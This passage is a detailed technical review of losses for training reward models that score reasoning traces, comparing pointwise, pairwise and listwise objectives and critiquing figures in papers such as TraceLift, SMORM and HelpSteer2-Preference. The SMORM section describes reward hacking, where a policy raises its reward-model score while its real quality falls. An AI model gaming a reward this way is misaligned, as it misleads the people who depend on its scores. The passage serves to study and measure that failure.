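Bailleux and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to predict these scores with five losses. Their separation ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the true scores. A ratio of 1 means the predicted scores are as spread out as the true ones, and 0 means every explanation gets the same predicted score. They then used reward models to train GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

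| Loss | Rank correlation with true scores | Separation ratio | PPO steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.512 | 0.089 | Never converged |
| Binary preference (Bradley–Terry) | 0.547 | 0.124 | 3,200 |
| RankNet | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG (a smoothed measure of ranking quality) | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.920 | 1,000 |

The PPO steps come from a cost comparison that used a different reward model, DeBERTa-v3. On the guitar example, the reward model trained with squared error scored the five explanations 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, while the one trained with ListNet scored them 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13. The policy trained with ListNet rewards reached a quality of 4.1 out of 5 and made errors in 9% of its explanations, compared with 3.2 and 18% for binary preference rewards and 2.9 and 34% for squared error. Bailleux and colleagues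 conclude that score gaps of 0.01 are too small for PPO to learn from.

### Was the squared-error baseline well trained?

Noise within the tiers probably does not explain why the baseline's predictions were so compressed. Four of the five tiers come from templates and are easy to tell apart. Any explanation that reads "The premise supports the hypothesis." is fair, and any that mentions penguins is almost certainly nonsense. Suppose a regression model learned only to recognise the tier and predict the middle of its range. Before the small adjustments, those five midpoints have a standard deviation of 0.251 and the true scores have one of 0.271, so the separation ratio would be 0.93. Noise within the tiers would therefore shrink the spread of the predictions by 7%, whereas the reported baseline shrank it by 91%.

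The baseline also fails a test that doesn't depend on how easy the tiers are. For predictions that correlate with the labels at $\rho$, squared error is lowest when the predictions' spread is $\rho$ times the labels' spread. The baseline's rank correlation was 0.512, so the best ratio of the two spreads would have been near 0.5, but the actual ratio was 0.089. Multiplying every score's distance from the average by nearly six would have lowered the loss, and the model's last linear layer can do that by itself. Squared error therefore can't explain the low ratio, and a learning rate that was too low or a bug is a more likely cause.

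Other figures in the paper don't fit together either:

- A model with a separation ratio of 0.089 can't have a squared error below about 0.06 on labels with these ranges, but the reported training loss is 0.034. (The loss is for training data and the ratio for validation data, which might explain some of the difference.)
- RankNet's scores reportedly span only 0.43. With every gap that small, no pair could have a loss below 0.50, yet the training loss is 0.11. Gold and nonsense never overlap, so RankNet should have driven them far apart.
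- RankNet is the Bradley–Terry loss summed over all pairs. The formula can't explain why it has a ratio of 0.341 and "binary preference" has 0.124, so the two runs must differ in their pairs or in some other way.
- The squared-error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG results for RoBERTa match those for DeBERTa-v3 to three decimal places. Elsewhere in the paper, RoBERTa with ListNet has a ratio of 0.765 instead of 0.920.

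The identical results suggest that the main comparison mixes two models. When both losses use DeBERTa-v3, ListNet has a ratio of 0.847 and squared error still has 0.089, so mixing models doesn't by itself explain the gap.

Four larger models, from Phi-2 to Mistral-7B, ranked the explanations perfectly when trained with ListNet. This is unlikely if the label ranges overlapped, because random draws would sometimes put a good explanation above a gold one, and no model can predict when. In the paper's comparison of labelling schemes, separate ranges gave a rank correlation of 1 and overlapping ranges gave 0.874, so the perfect results probably come from an easier version of the data. Bailleux and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that good data matter more than model size, but the task may equally have been too easy to distinguish the models.

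The paper also reports that models trained with ListNet ranked 87% of pairs in the intended order, compared with 76% for RankNet and 62% for squared error. The intended order came from the design of the tiers, and no new annotators took part, although the paper lists these figures under human validation.

A simple check would be to retrain the baseline from the released code with a few learning rates. A squared-error model listed on Hugging Face as *LLM judge reward model* isn't enough to answer this question, because it uses Llama 3 8B, which isn't one of the paper's seven models, and its page gives no scores.

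The PPO result needs a separate check because training included a penalty, weighted at 0.1, for moving away from the original model. Rewards that differ by only 0.01 will have little influence against such a penalty, whether or not they are accurate. GRPO would remove much of this problem because it rescales the rewards within each rollout group. Multiplying the squared-error rewards by ten before training would show whether the policy failed because the rewards were small or because they were wrong, but Bailleux and colleagues don't report trying it. They also state that PPO ran for 3,000 steps, which is inconsistent with a run that converged after 3,200.

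The study therefore gives little reason to think that squared error inevitably flattens scores. The tenfold difference in separation is stronger evidence about this baseline than about regression in general. Noisy labels do compress a regression model's predictions, though, and a loss that rewards the right order could well help.

### Ties, noisy pairs and cycles

Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie. Developers usually leave tied pairs out, as RankNet does and as *Rewarding DINO* (2026) does when training reward models for robots. The reward model then never learns that two traces are equally good and may put any gap between their scores. A developer could instead count a tie as half a win for each trace, which makes the loss lowest when the scores are equal. ListNet handles ties without any change, because it gives equal labels equal probabilities.

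Near-ties cause more trouble because RankNet treats a label of 0.36 as a clear win over 0.35, even though a second run of the judge might reverse them. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the weakness of public preference data to such subtle or inconsistent pairs. They cut a pool of about 378,000 pairs to roughly 80,000, and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently beat the modified versions they tried, including ones with margins.

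Bailleux and colleagues conclude that listwise losses do best when quality tiers are well separated and that pairwise losses cope better with noisy natural annotations. Their results match the first claim but not the second, since ListNet beat RankNet on all four datasets where they compare the two. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* argues that listwise losses handle noise better, because they take the full set of outputs into account, while a single noisy pairwise comparison can push down an output that is strong relative to the whole set.

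Whether RankNet or ListNet works better with noisy labels may depend on where the noise comes from. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives the worst of five traces the top score. RankNet then gets four wrong pairs, and each can push the trace's score up with a gradient magnitude of almost 1. In ListNet, with labels between 0 and 1, the trace's target probability can't exceed about 0.40, so the total upward gradient magnitude stays below that. If the judge instead compares traces two at a time and gets one comparison wrong, only one of the ten pairs in a pairwise loss is wrong. ListNet can't use these comparisons directly because it needs a score for each trace.

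Separate comparisons can also contradict one another. Suppose a judge ranks three traces on rigour, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever of two traces wins on more of them. The orders are A, B, C for rigour, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three traces score the same, so the reward model would treat them as equal even though the judge had a preference in every pair. Pointwise labels can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order, but they require the judge to decide how much weight to give rigour relative to brevity.

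## Combining rankings and rubric scores in one objective

Rubric scores put traces from every problem on one scale, and rankings train the reward model to order traces for the same problem. TraceLift adds a ranking loss to its rubric losses and applies them all to the same score. Other methods give each kind of supervision its own output on a shared network, or train on one kind and then the other.

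### TraceLift's weighted sum

For each update, Han and colleagues take one reference trace and four flawed traces from the same training group. The reward model reads the five traces separately, so one trace's score can't depend on which others are in the group. Only the ranking loss compares them. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{dim}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{total}} + 0.7\,L_{\text{rank}}, \qquad L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

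The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the five dimension heads, and the second is the Huber loss of the total head, which predicts the judge's overall score. The third term is the ranking loss, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the final scores of a better and a worse trace. Each final score averages the dimension score with the total head's output, so the ranking loss trains all six heads.

Suppose an update uses five traces for the bakery problem. The scores and dimension losses below are invented, except those for the slip, which come from the head probabilities in the earlier example, with classes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the labels. The ranking loss compares each flawed trace with the reference.

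| Trace | Overall label | Total head | Final score | Dimension loss | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.25 | – |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Wrong operation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Premature answer | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Verbose filler | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Han and colleagues don't say how they average over traces and pairs. If we take the mean over the five traces and over the four pairs, the loss is 0.716 + 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.452 = 1.03. The total head contributes almost nothing, because its errors are small and squaring makes them smaller. The ranking term contributes nearly a third, even though the model already puts the reference far ahead of every flawed trace.

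### A ranking loss that never levels off

Final scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two traces can't exceed 1, and the ranking loss can't fall below $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.313. This floor does no harm by itself, since adding a constant to a loss doesn't change the training. The loss's slope with respect to the gap is a bigger concern. With unbounded scores, its size, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, approaches zero as the gap widens, but here it falls only from 0.5 at a tie to 0.269 at the largest possible gap.

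On held-out mathematics problems, TraceLift's reward model gave reference traces an average score of 0.933 and flawed traces 0.273. At the reported mean gap of 0.659, the slope of the ranking loss is 0.341, about two thirds of its value at a tie. The ranking loss therefore keeps widening gaps that are already wide, and the Huber loss is needed to keep the scores near their labels.

The published formulas show how far the total head would have to drift from its labels before the two losses balanced. For a single pair, with each trace's Huber loss counted once and not averaged, the ranking term's gradient on the total head's output has a magnitude of 0.7 × 0.341 × 0.5 = 0.119. The final 0.5 is the total head's share of the final score. The Huber term's gradient acts in the opposite direction, with a magnitude of 0.5 times the error. The two balance when the head's output is about 0.24 above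 the label for the better trace and 0.24 below it for the worse one. (Both gradients pass through the head's sigmoid, so its slope cancels.) Han and colleagues do not report this result, which is calculated from their formulas.

A reference labelled 1.0 can't score above its label, so the drift would be in the flawed traces' scores. A trace with an arithmetic slip, labelled 0.36, would end up scoring about 0.12. Averaging over five traces and four pairs, as in the table, makes the drift for a flawed trace slightly larger, at 0.30. The dimension heads' scores would drift much less, by at most 0.03 in the same calculation with equal weights and a single pair.

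The trained model doesn't seem to have drifted that far. Its total score was off by 0.105 on average. Flawed traces made up 86% of the held-out set, so a typical shift of 0.24 would have produced a larger error. Training may have stopped before the losses balanced, or the code may weight them differently from either assumption here.

The two losses conflict because the same gap means different things in each. Labels of 1.0 and 0.35 set a target gap of 0.65. In the Bradley–Terry loss, a gap of 0.65 corresponds to a 66% chance that the judge prefers the better trace, so the two losses would agree only if the judge chose the wrong trace a third of the time. Multiplying the gap by 10 inside the sigmoid would largely remove the conflict. The slope at a gap of 0.659 would then be 0.014, while the slope for a tied pair would be much steeper than it is now.

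### How search engineers repaired the conflict

Engineers of search and advertising systems faced this problem well before developers of reward models did. A search engine has to put the best results first, but an advertising system also uses the predicted chance of a click to set prices, so the size of the score matters as well as the order.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, show why adding a regression loss to a ranking loss can leave both worse off. Suppose three results for one query have click probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The regression loss applies a sigmoid to each score $s_i$ and is lowest when the result equals the click probability. This puts the first result's score 3.04 above the third's. The ranking loss instead compares each result's share of the total:

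$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \quad\text{should equal}\quad \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}$$

where $P_i$ is the click probability. The shares match when the first score is only $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or 1.10, above the third. Both losses put the results in the right order, but no set of scores minimises both. In this example the ranking loss narrows the gaps, whereas in TraceLift it widens them.

They fix this by computing the shares from $\sigma(s_i)$ instead of $e^{s_i}$. When the regression loss is at its minimum, the three sigmoids equal 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their shares are then 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which minimize the ranking loss, so the same scores minimize both losses. Sigmoids of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 have the same shares and would also minimize the ranking loss, but not the regression loss.

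Bai and colleagues tested ranking and regression losses, alone and combined, on three public collections of search data. On Web30K, which has 31,531 queries, the ranking loss alone and the regression loss alone ordered results about equally well, scoring 0.458 and 0.463 on a standard measure of ranking quality. But the ranking model's log loss, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities, was 23.8, compared with 0.60 for the regression model. The repaired combination had the best or a competitive result on both kinds of measure across the three collections. Google deployed it in YouTube's search.

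An older solution is to train on rankings and convert the scores to probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling does this by fitting a single sigmoid curve to all the scores. This would probably not be enough for reasoning traces, because a ranking loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each problem's scores, and one curve can't remove a different constant for each problem.

Bai and colleagues' repair would suit TraceLift, whose scores already lie between 0 and 1. The ranking loss could compare each trace's share of the group's total score with its share of the group's total label. For a reference labelled 1.0 and a slip labelled 0.35, the target shares are 0.74 and 0.26, and the loss's slope would be zero once the scores matched the labels. However, shares, unlike differences, change when a judge scores every trace for a problem 0.2 too high, so the repaired loss would provide less of the protection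 against shared label errors that makes ranking attractive.

*A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) describes a practical problem with adding a ranking loss to a regression loss. A ranking loss needs all the items for a query in the same batch, so developers can shuffle the training data by query but not by item. The regression loss is then computed on clusters of related examples, as in TraceLift, which has five traces per problem. The paper recommends separate network structures for the two losses, with a cut-off that stops the gradients of one from reaching the other.

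### Separate heads on a shared network

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMORM, a reward model with two heads on a shared network. One head learns from preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity with squared error. The training objective is the sum of the two losses. The preferences and ratings can come from different datasets with no prompts or responses in common.

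The preference head can produce arbitrarily wide gaps without directly changing the attribute scores, which avoids the conflict in TraceLift's total head. The two losses can still conflict in the shared network, though Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the losses help each other there.

They start by showing that accurate scores imply accurate preferences. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so an error in the gap between two scores causes an error at most a quarter as large in the predicted preference. Write $a$ and $b$ for the errors in the two scores. The error in the gap is $a-b$, and

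$$\mathbb{E}(a-b)^2 = \mathbb{E}a^2 + \mathbb{E}b^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}ab$$

If the errors are uncorrelated and average zero, the last term is zero and the right side is twice the mean squared error. This gives the paper's bound on the average preference error, $\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$, though the paper doesn't state the condition. If the two errors are always equal and opposite, the right side reaches its maximum of four times the mean squared error, so the bound that always holds is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\text{MSE}}$. For a mean squared error of 0.01, the two bounds are 0.035 and 0.05, so the missing condition hardly affects the argument.

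The reverse implication is false, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but makes the squared error very large. The lemma therefore gives a reason to expect regression to help ranking, but not the reverse.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues rely on a second result about the shared network to argue that each head benefits from the other's labels. Each set of labels carries information about the network's best parameters (its Fisher information). Using both sets adds this information together, so the parameter estimates vary less from one sample of data to another. With enough data, both heads should then have lower squared error than if trained alone.

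This works only if both sets of labels fit the same underlying parameters. Separate heads allow some disagreement, because each can weight the shared features differently. But if preferences and ratings depend on different features, and the network lacks the capacity to represent both well, joint training produces a compromise that more data won't correct. The proof doesn't account for such a compromise, because it assumes that the estimates have almost no bias. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with squared error and Gaussian noise.

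TraceLift's labels could violate the assumption slightly. The rankings come from how Han and colleagues built the groups, while the rubric scores come from an LLM judge. If the judge scores fluent traces too high, that bias will affect the rubric scores but not the rankings.

A further theorem states that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

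where $r_s$ is the preference score, $r_m$ is the average attribute score, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The proof assumes that preferences and attribute ratings are positively related overall, which is reasonable. However, the paper never estimates $\varepsilon$, and a large $\varepsilon$ would make the guarantee empty. A response with a higher preference score also gets only a higher guaranteed minimum, and its actual attribute score could still be lower.

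### What joint training achieved

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score in chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether it can detect subtle errors without being influenced by style. Each cell gives a head's accuracy when trained alone, then its accuracy in SMORM.

| Base model and number of preferences | Preference head, RewardBench | Attribute head, RewardBench | Attribute head, RM-Bench |
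|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |

Joint training helped in every case, but it also used more data, so some of the gain surely comes from the extra examples. In the last row, the attribute head alone was trained on about 20,000 rated responses, while SMORM was trained on those plus 40,000 preferences.

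A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B controls for this by giving the joint model no new annotations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined the attribute ratings into one score per response and derived preferences from those scores. Joint training raised the attribute head's accuracy on RewardBench from 51.3 to 56.8 with one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 with another. TraceLift's rankings similarly add little to what its rubric scores already imply. But the attribute heads trained alone were barely better than guessing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether derived preferences would help a reward model that already works.

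The results for reasoning are less favourable. In three of the four settings in the table, at least one other training method beat SMORM's preference head on RewardBench's reasoning category. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 preferences, SMORM scored 62.7, and a Bradley–Terry model with a margin scored 72.7. The category also compares correct solutions with incorrect ones, so a score on it is weak evidence of whether a model can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer.

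The results did not depend heavily on the relative weight of the two losses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues weighted the attribute loss at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the preference loss. Both heads beat their separately trained versions except at the smallest and largest weights, where the head whose loss had less weight did slightly worse than its separately trained version.

They also tested SMORM against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model while its real quality falls. They used the scores of a larger reward model, trained on far more preferences, as a stand-in for real quality. When they trained a policy against an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the larger model's scores rose slowly and then fell, while the ordinary model's scores kept climbing. When they used SMORM instead, its scores and the larger model's both kept rising. The same was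 true of best-of-N selection with up to 405 responses per prompt.

In a harder test, the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. SMORM again did best, although with Mistral 7B the ordinary model showed no clear reward hacking either. Averaging the scores of separate preference and attribute models worked well in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-N selection it did worse than using the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

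In the harder test, SMORM's attribute scores suggest that the policy trained against the ordinary model became more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. With SMORM as the reward, all five attributes improved. These scores come from one of SMORM's own heads, so they aren't independent evidence. GPT-4o compared responses to 500 prompts and preferred the SMORM-trained policy to the ordinary one 75.7% of the time with 40,000 preferences and 71.3% with 400,000.

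### Regression first, ranking second

Before SMORM, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, October 2024) combined the two kinds of supervision in stages. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt and then compared them directly. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the direct comparisons contained information that the five-point ratings had missed.

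Annotators also graded each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried two ways of using this strength, $m$, alongside the regular Bradley–Terry loss. With $\Delta$ as the better response's score minus the worse one's, the losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss sets a larger target gap for pairs with a stronger preference. The scaled loss instead gives those pairs more weight, as if a pair with preference strength $m$ appeared $m$ times in the data. If $m$ is 3 and the right response scores 1 point higher than the wrong one, the margin loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty for a correct ordering, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the wrong response scores 3 points higher, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

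They trained 70-billion-parameter models with each loss, starting from either an ordinary language model or a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings by regression. The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench.

| Preference loss | No regression first | Regression first |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

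Regression alone scored 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on it. The gain of 0.7 points is small for a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, which tends to inflate every score in the table.

When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues replaced the direct comparisons with preferences derived from the helpfulness ratings, the model scored 92.9 after the second stage, no better than with regression alone. The gain from the second stage therefore seems to come from new information in the comparisons, not from the change of loss. When they reversed the stages, the model scored 92.2. They suggest that a Bradley–Terry model is a poor starting point for regression because its scores can run from about −35 to 5, far outside the ratings' 0-to-4 range.

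The order that worked has a serious drawback for a method like TraceLift, because nothing in the second stage preserves the scale that the model learned in the first. In a slightly improved version of the best model, scores on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Because TraceLift multiplies the quality score by executor uplift, a trace that helped the executor would lose reward if its quality score were negative. A sigmoid on the output would make the scores positive but wouldn't restore the scale.

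### Does TraceLift need its ranking loss?

Han and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove one of the reward model's losses or change the weights of 0.5 and 0.7. Their ablations change the policy's reward but not how the reward model is trained. No published study seems to have run these tests on a combined loss for reasoning traces. Bailleux and colleagues compared ranking and regression losses individually, using explanations of sentence pairs rather than reasoning traces.

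The ranking loss may not add much, because the judge's scores already imply an ordering. On average, they put the flawed mathematics traces far below the references, so a model that fitted them reasonably well would order nearly every pair correctly without a ranking loss. TraceLift also lacks the direct comparisons that seem to have produced the gain in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The ranking loss could correct some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses an injected error and gives the trace 0.95, the regression loss trains the reward model to repeat the mistake. The ranking loss still lowers the flawed trace's score relative to the reference's, because the ranking comes from how the group was built. This correction would matter more for programming, where the judge's scores are less reliable.

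Retraining the model without the ranking loss, and again without the rubric losses, would settle most of this. The comparison should include both the error in the absolute scores and the share of pairs ranked correctly, because a ranking loss could easily improve the ranking while making the absolute scores less accurate.

### Getting absolute scores from comparisons

Comparisons are often cheaper to collect than ratings, so some researchers use them to train judges that score one response at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a critique of a response and then a score, using only pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one.

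For each pair of responses, the model writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each with a score. A score for the preferred response earns a reward of +1 if it exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it falls below the preferred response's average by the same margin, and −1 otherwise. The margin grows with the strength of the annotators' preference. GRPO then compares the four rewards for each response with one another and updates the model.

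Song and colleagues compared IRPM with other reward models, all trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons that includes mathematics and code.

| Training method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
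| Judge that reads both responses together | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM nearly matches the judge that compares responses directly, and it needs only one evaluation per response during policy training. Part of its lead over the first two methods comes from writing a critique before scoring. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the critique lowered the average by 2.4 points.

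One failed version used the Bradley–Terry preference probability itself as the reward, so widening the gap between two scores always increased the reward, even when their order was already right. The scores spread towards the extremes and training collapsed. Song and colleagues attribute this to combining the reward with GRPO, which magnifies differences within each group. Such a collapse is unlikely in TraceLift, which trains its reward model by ordinary gradient descent and has labels that anchor the scores. But its ranking loss also rewards ever wider gaps.

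Song and colleagues describe IRPM's scores as calibrated and comparable across sets of candidates. The model scores each response separately, so adding a candidate can't change the existing scores. But its training only compares responses to the same prompt, so any agreement in score level across prompts has to come from what the language model learned about grading before this training.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also learns from preference pairs, but it alternates between training two models, one that writes a rubric for the prompt and one that grades each response against it. Such training might be necessary because ordinary prompted models do worse when they grade responses separately. With one model writing the rubrics and another judging, the average score over ten tests was 71.3 when the judge saw both responses together and 42.1 when it graded them separately. Ties between the separate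 grades may partly explain the lower score.

Rankings can also be used to train a model that writes rubrics. *Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a research agent, which searches the web in several steps and then writes a report. At each step, several LLM judges each rank the same four possible next actions, and adding up each action's positions gives a consensus ranking. The rubric writer then produces a short list of weighted criteria, and another language model scores each action by the weighted fraction of the criteria that the action satisfies.

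The main reward for the rubric depends on Spearman's rank correlation between the order it produces and the consensus:

$$r = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $d_i$ is the difference between an action's two ranks. If the rubric swaps the top two of four actions, the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 0.8 and the reward is 0.9. A complete reversal earns 0, and a random order earns 0.5 on average. A rubric that merely sounds sensible therefore earns no more than chance.

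Kang and colleagues chose rankings because they consider LLM judges' absolute scores poorly calibrated across prompts. Their "expert ranking" is a consensus among LLM judges, so a rubric can receive the maximum reward by reproducing biases that the judges share. The reward also depends only on the order of the four actions, so, like a ranking loss, it leaves the level of the rubric's scores arbitrary.

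## Whether the scorer works on new problems and new subjects

On unfamiliar material, a reward model can keep one ability and lose another. It might still rank traces for the same problem correctly but score every trace in a new subject 0.2 too high. Or its overall score might stay accurate while one rubric dimension stops being meaningful, such as calculation correctness for a legal argument with no calculations. Most published tests measure only the ranking, and most of them treat the trace with the correct final answer as the better one, so they are weaker evidence about reasoning quality than they appear to be.

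### New problems with familiar flaws

The easiest test uses new problems whose flawed traces come from the same process as the training data. Han and colleagues set aside 299 GSM8K groups, used their mathematics scorer to grade all 2,186 traces in them, and compared each reference with every flawed trace for its problem. The reference scored higher in 99.15% of the 1,887 pairs and came first in 96.32% of the groups. A random pick would find the reference about 14% of the time.

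Those percentages correspond to 16 misordered pairs in 11 groups, so some groups contain more than one. Mistakes scattered at random would have affected nearly 16 groups. They may cluster because the reference itself got a low score in some groups. The table converts the published accuracy for each flaw into a number of mistakes.

| Flaw | Pairs | Misordered | Mean gap below the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
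| Arithmetic slip | 271 | 6 | 0.520 |
| Dropped case | 195 | 3 | 0.614 |
| Unsupported jump | 286 | 2 | 0.648 |
| Verbose filler | 292 | 2 | 0.697 |
| Premature answer | 281 | 1 | 0.650 |
| Unit mismatch | 264 | 1 | 0.730 |
| Wrong operation | 298 | 1 | 0.733 |

Arithmetic slips were the hardest to catch, at 97.79%. A slip can change one number and leave the method intact, so the scorer has to check the calculation. The other counts are too small to rank the flaws by difficulty.

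The scorer also learned some of the differences among flawed traces. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.791 with the judge's. A scorer that put every reference on top and ordered the rest at random would reach only about 0.35 on groups like these. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, 0.791 requires a correlation of nearly 0.7 among the flawed traces alone. Some of that correlation may come from recognising the type of flaw, since both the judge and the scorer gave wrong operations lower scores than arithmetic slips on average.

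The dimension heads' accuracy, as noted earlier, was only about 67%. An invented pair shows how both results can hold at once.

| Dimension | Reference: label | Reference: predicted | Slip: label | Slip: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Solution strategy | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Step coherence | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Calculation correctness | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer support | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

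Three of the ten predicted classes are wrong, which is close to the real error rate. Each is off by only one class, which changes a trace's score by 0.05 with equal weights. The reference scores 0.95 and the slip 0.40 with the predicted classes, so a tie would take 11 more one-class errors, all narrowing the gap.

The labels also make the class test harder. Raw judge scores of 5.9 and 6.1 fall into different classes, so noise in the judge's grading guarantees some misses. Pair accuracy is the measure that matters for finding the reference, but anyone who wants to know which aspect of a trace is weak has to rely on the heads that are wrong a third of the time.

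Some of the total scores were also far off. The average error was 0.105, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.156. If the errors had followed a bell curve, it would have been about 0.13, so the scorer must have been off by well over one point on the judge's ten-point scale for a minority of traces.

Han and colleagues write that their goal is "not to claim broad reward-model generalization beyond the construction distribution". That caution is right, because this test can't rule out that the scorer relies on signs of editing. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions may have been in the training data of the scorer's base model. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for programming, where the judge's labels are probably least reliable.

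### Traces that models wrote themselves

Zhang and colleagues trained their Thinking Reward Model on TRM-Preference. The model compared traces that nobody had deliberately damaged, and it agreed with the labels on 88.6% of 1,497 validation pairs. Two process reward models did worse on the same pairs. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B agreed with 62.5% of the labels and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with 46.3%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

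This comparison was hardly fair to the two models, which were trained to spot wrong steps. Both traces in every pair reach the right answer, and half of the ME² criteria concern wasted effort, which that training doesn't teach them to penalise. The low scores show that step correctness is a poor guide to this judge's preferences, but they are little evidence of how well the two models spot wrong steps.

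The 88.6% figure is about as high as one could expect. Zhang and colleagues had other judges label 400 pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-5.4 agreed with 93.0% of the original labels, Claude Opus 4.6 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 86.3%, close to the human experts' 90.0%. The Thinking Reward Model has only 8 billion parameters, but it was trained on 103,000 of the labelling model's decisions, including any biases in them.

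The validation pairs come from the same seven models as the training pairs, so a reward model that had learned to favour one model's style would be more accurate on both sets because of it. The paper also doesn't state whether the validation problems were absent from the training data. A problem could supply up to four pairs, so a split by pair could put the same problem, or even the same trace, in both sets.

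### Choosing among 16 competition solutions

In best-of-N selection, one model writes all the candidates, so the scorer cannot tell them apart by author. Zhang and colleagues ran this selection on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems per year. The Thinking Reward Model received only the reasoning traces, while the two process reward models also received the final responses.

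The largest gain came on the 2024 problems, with Qwen3-8B writing the solutions. A single solution was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the one that the Thinking Reward Model chose from 16. The reward model had compared only traces with correct answers in training, so whatever it learned there about well-organised reasoning transferred to telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The gains on the 2025 problems were smaller when larger models wrote the solutions. The last three columns give the accuracy of the solution chosen from 16.

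| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | ReasonFlux-PRM | Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

The Thinking Reward Model leads narrowly in both rows. Zhang and colleagues repeated each test five times, making 150 selections, so a lead of 2.0 points over the better process reward model amounts to three selections. The more useful finding is that a scorer trained without any wrong answers could match two trained directly on correctness.

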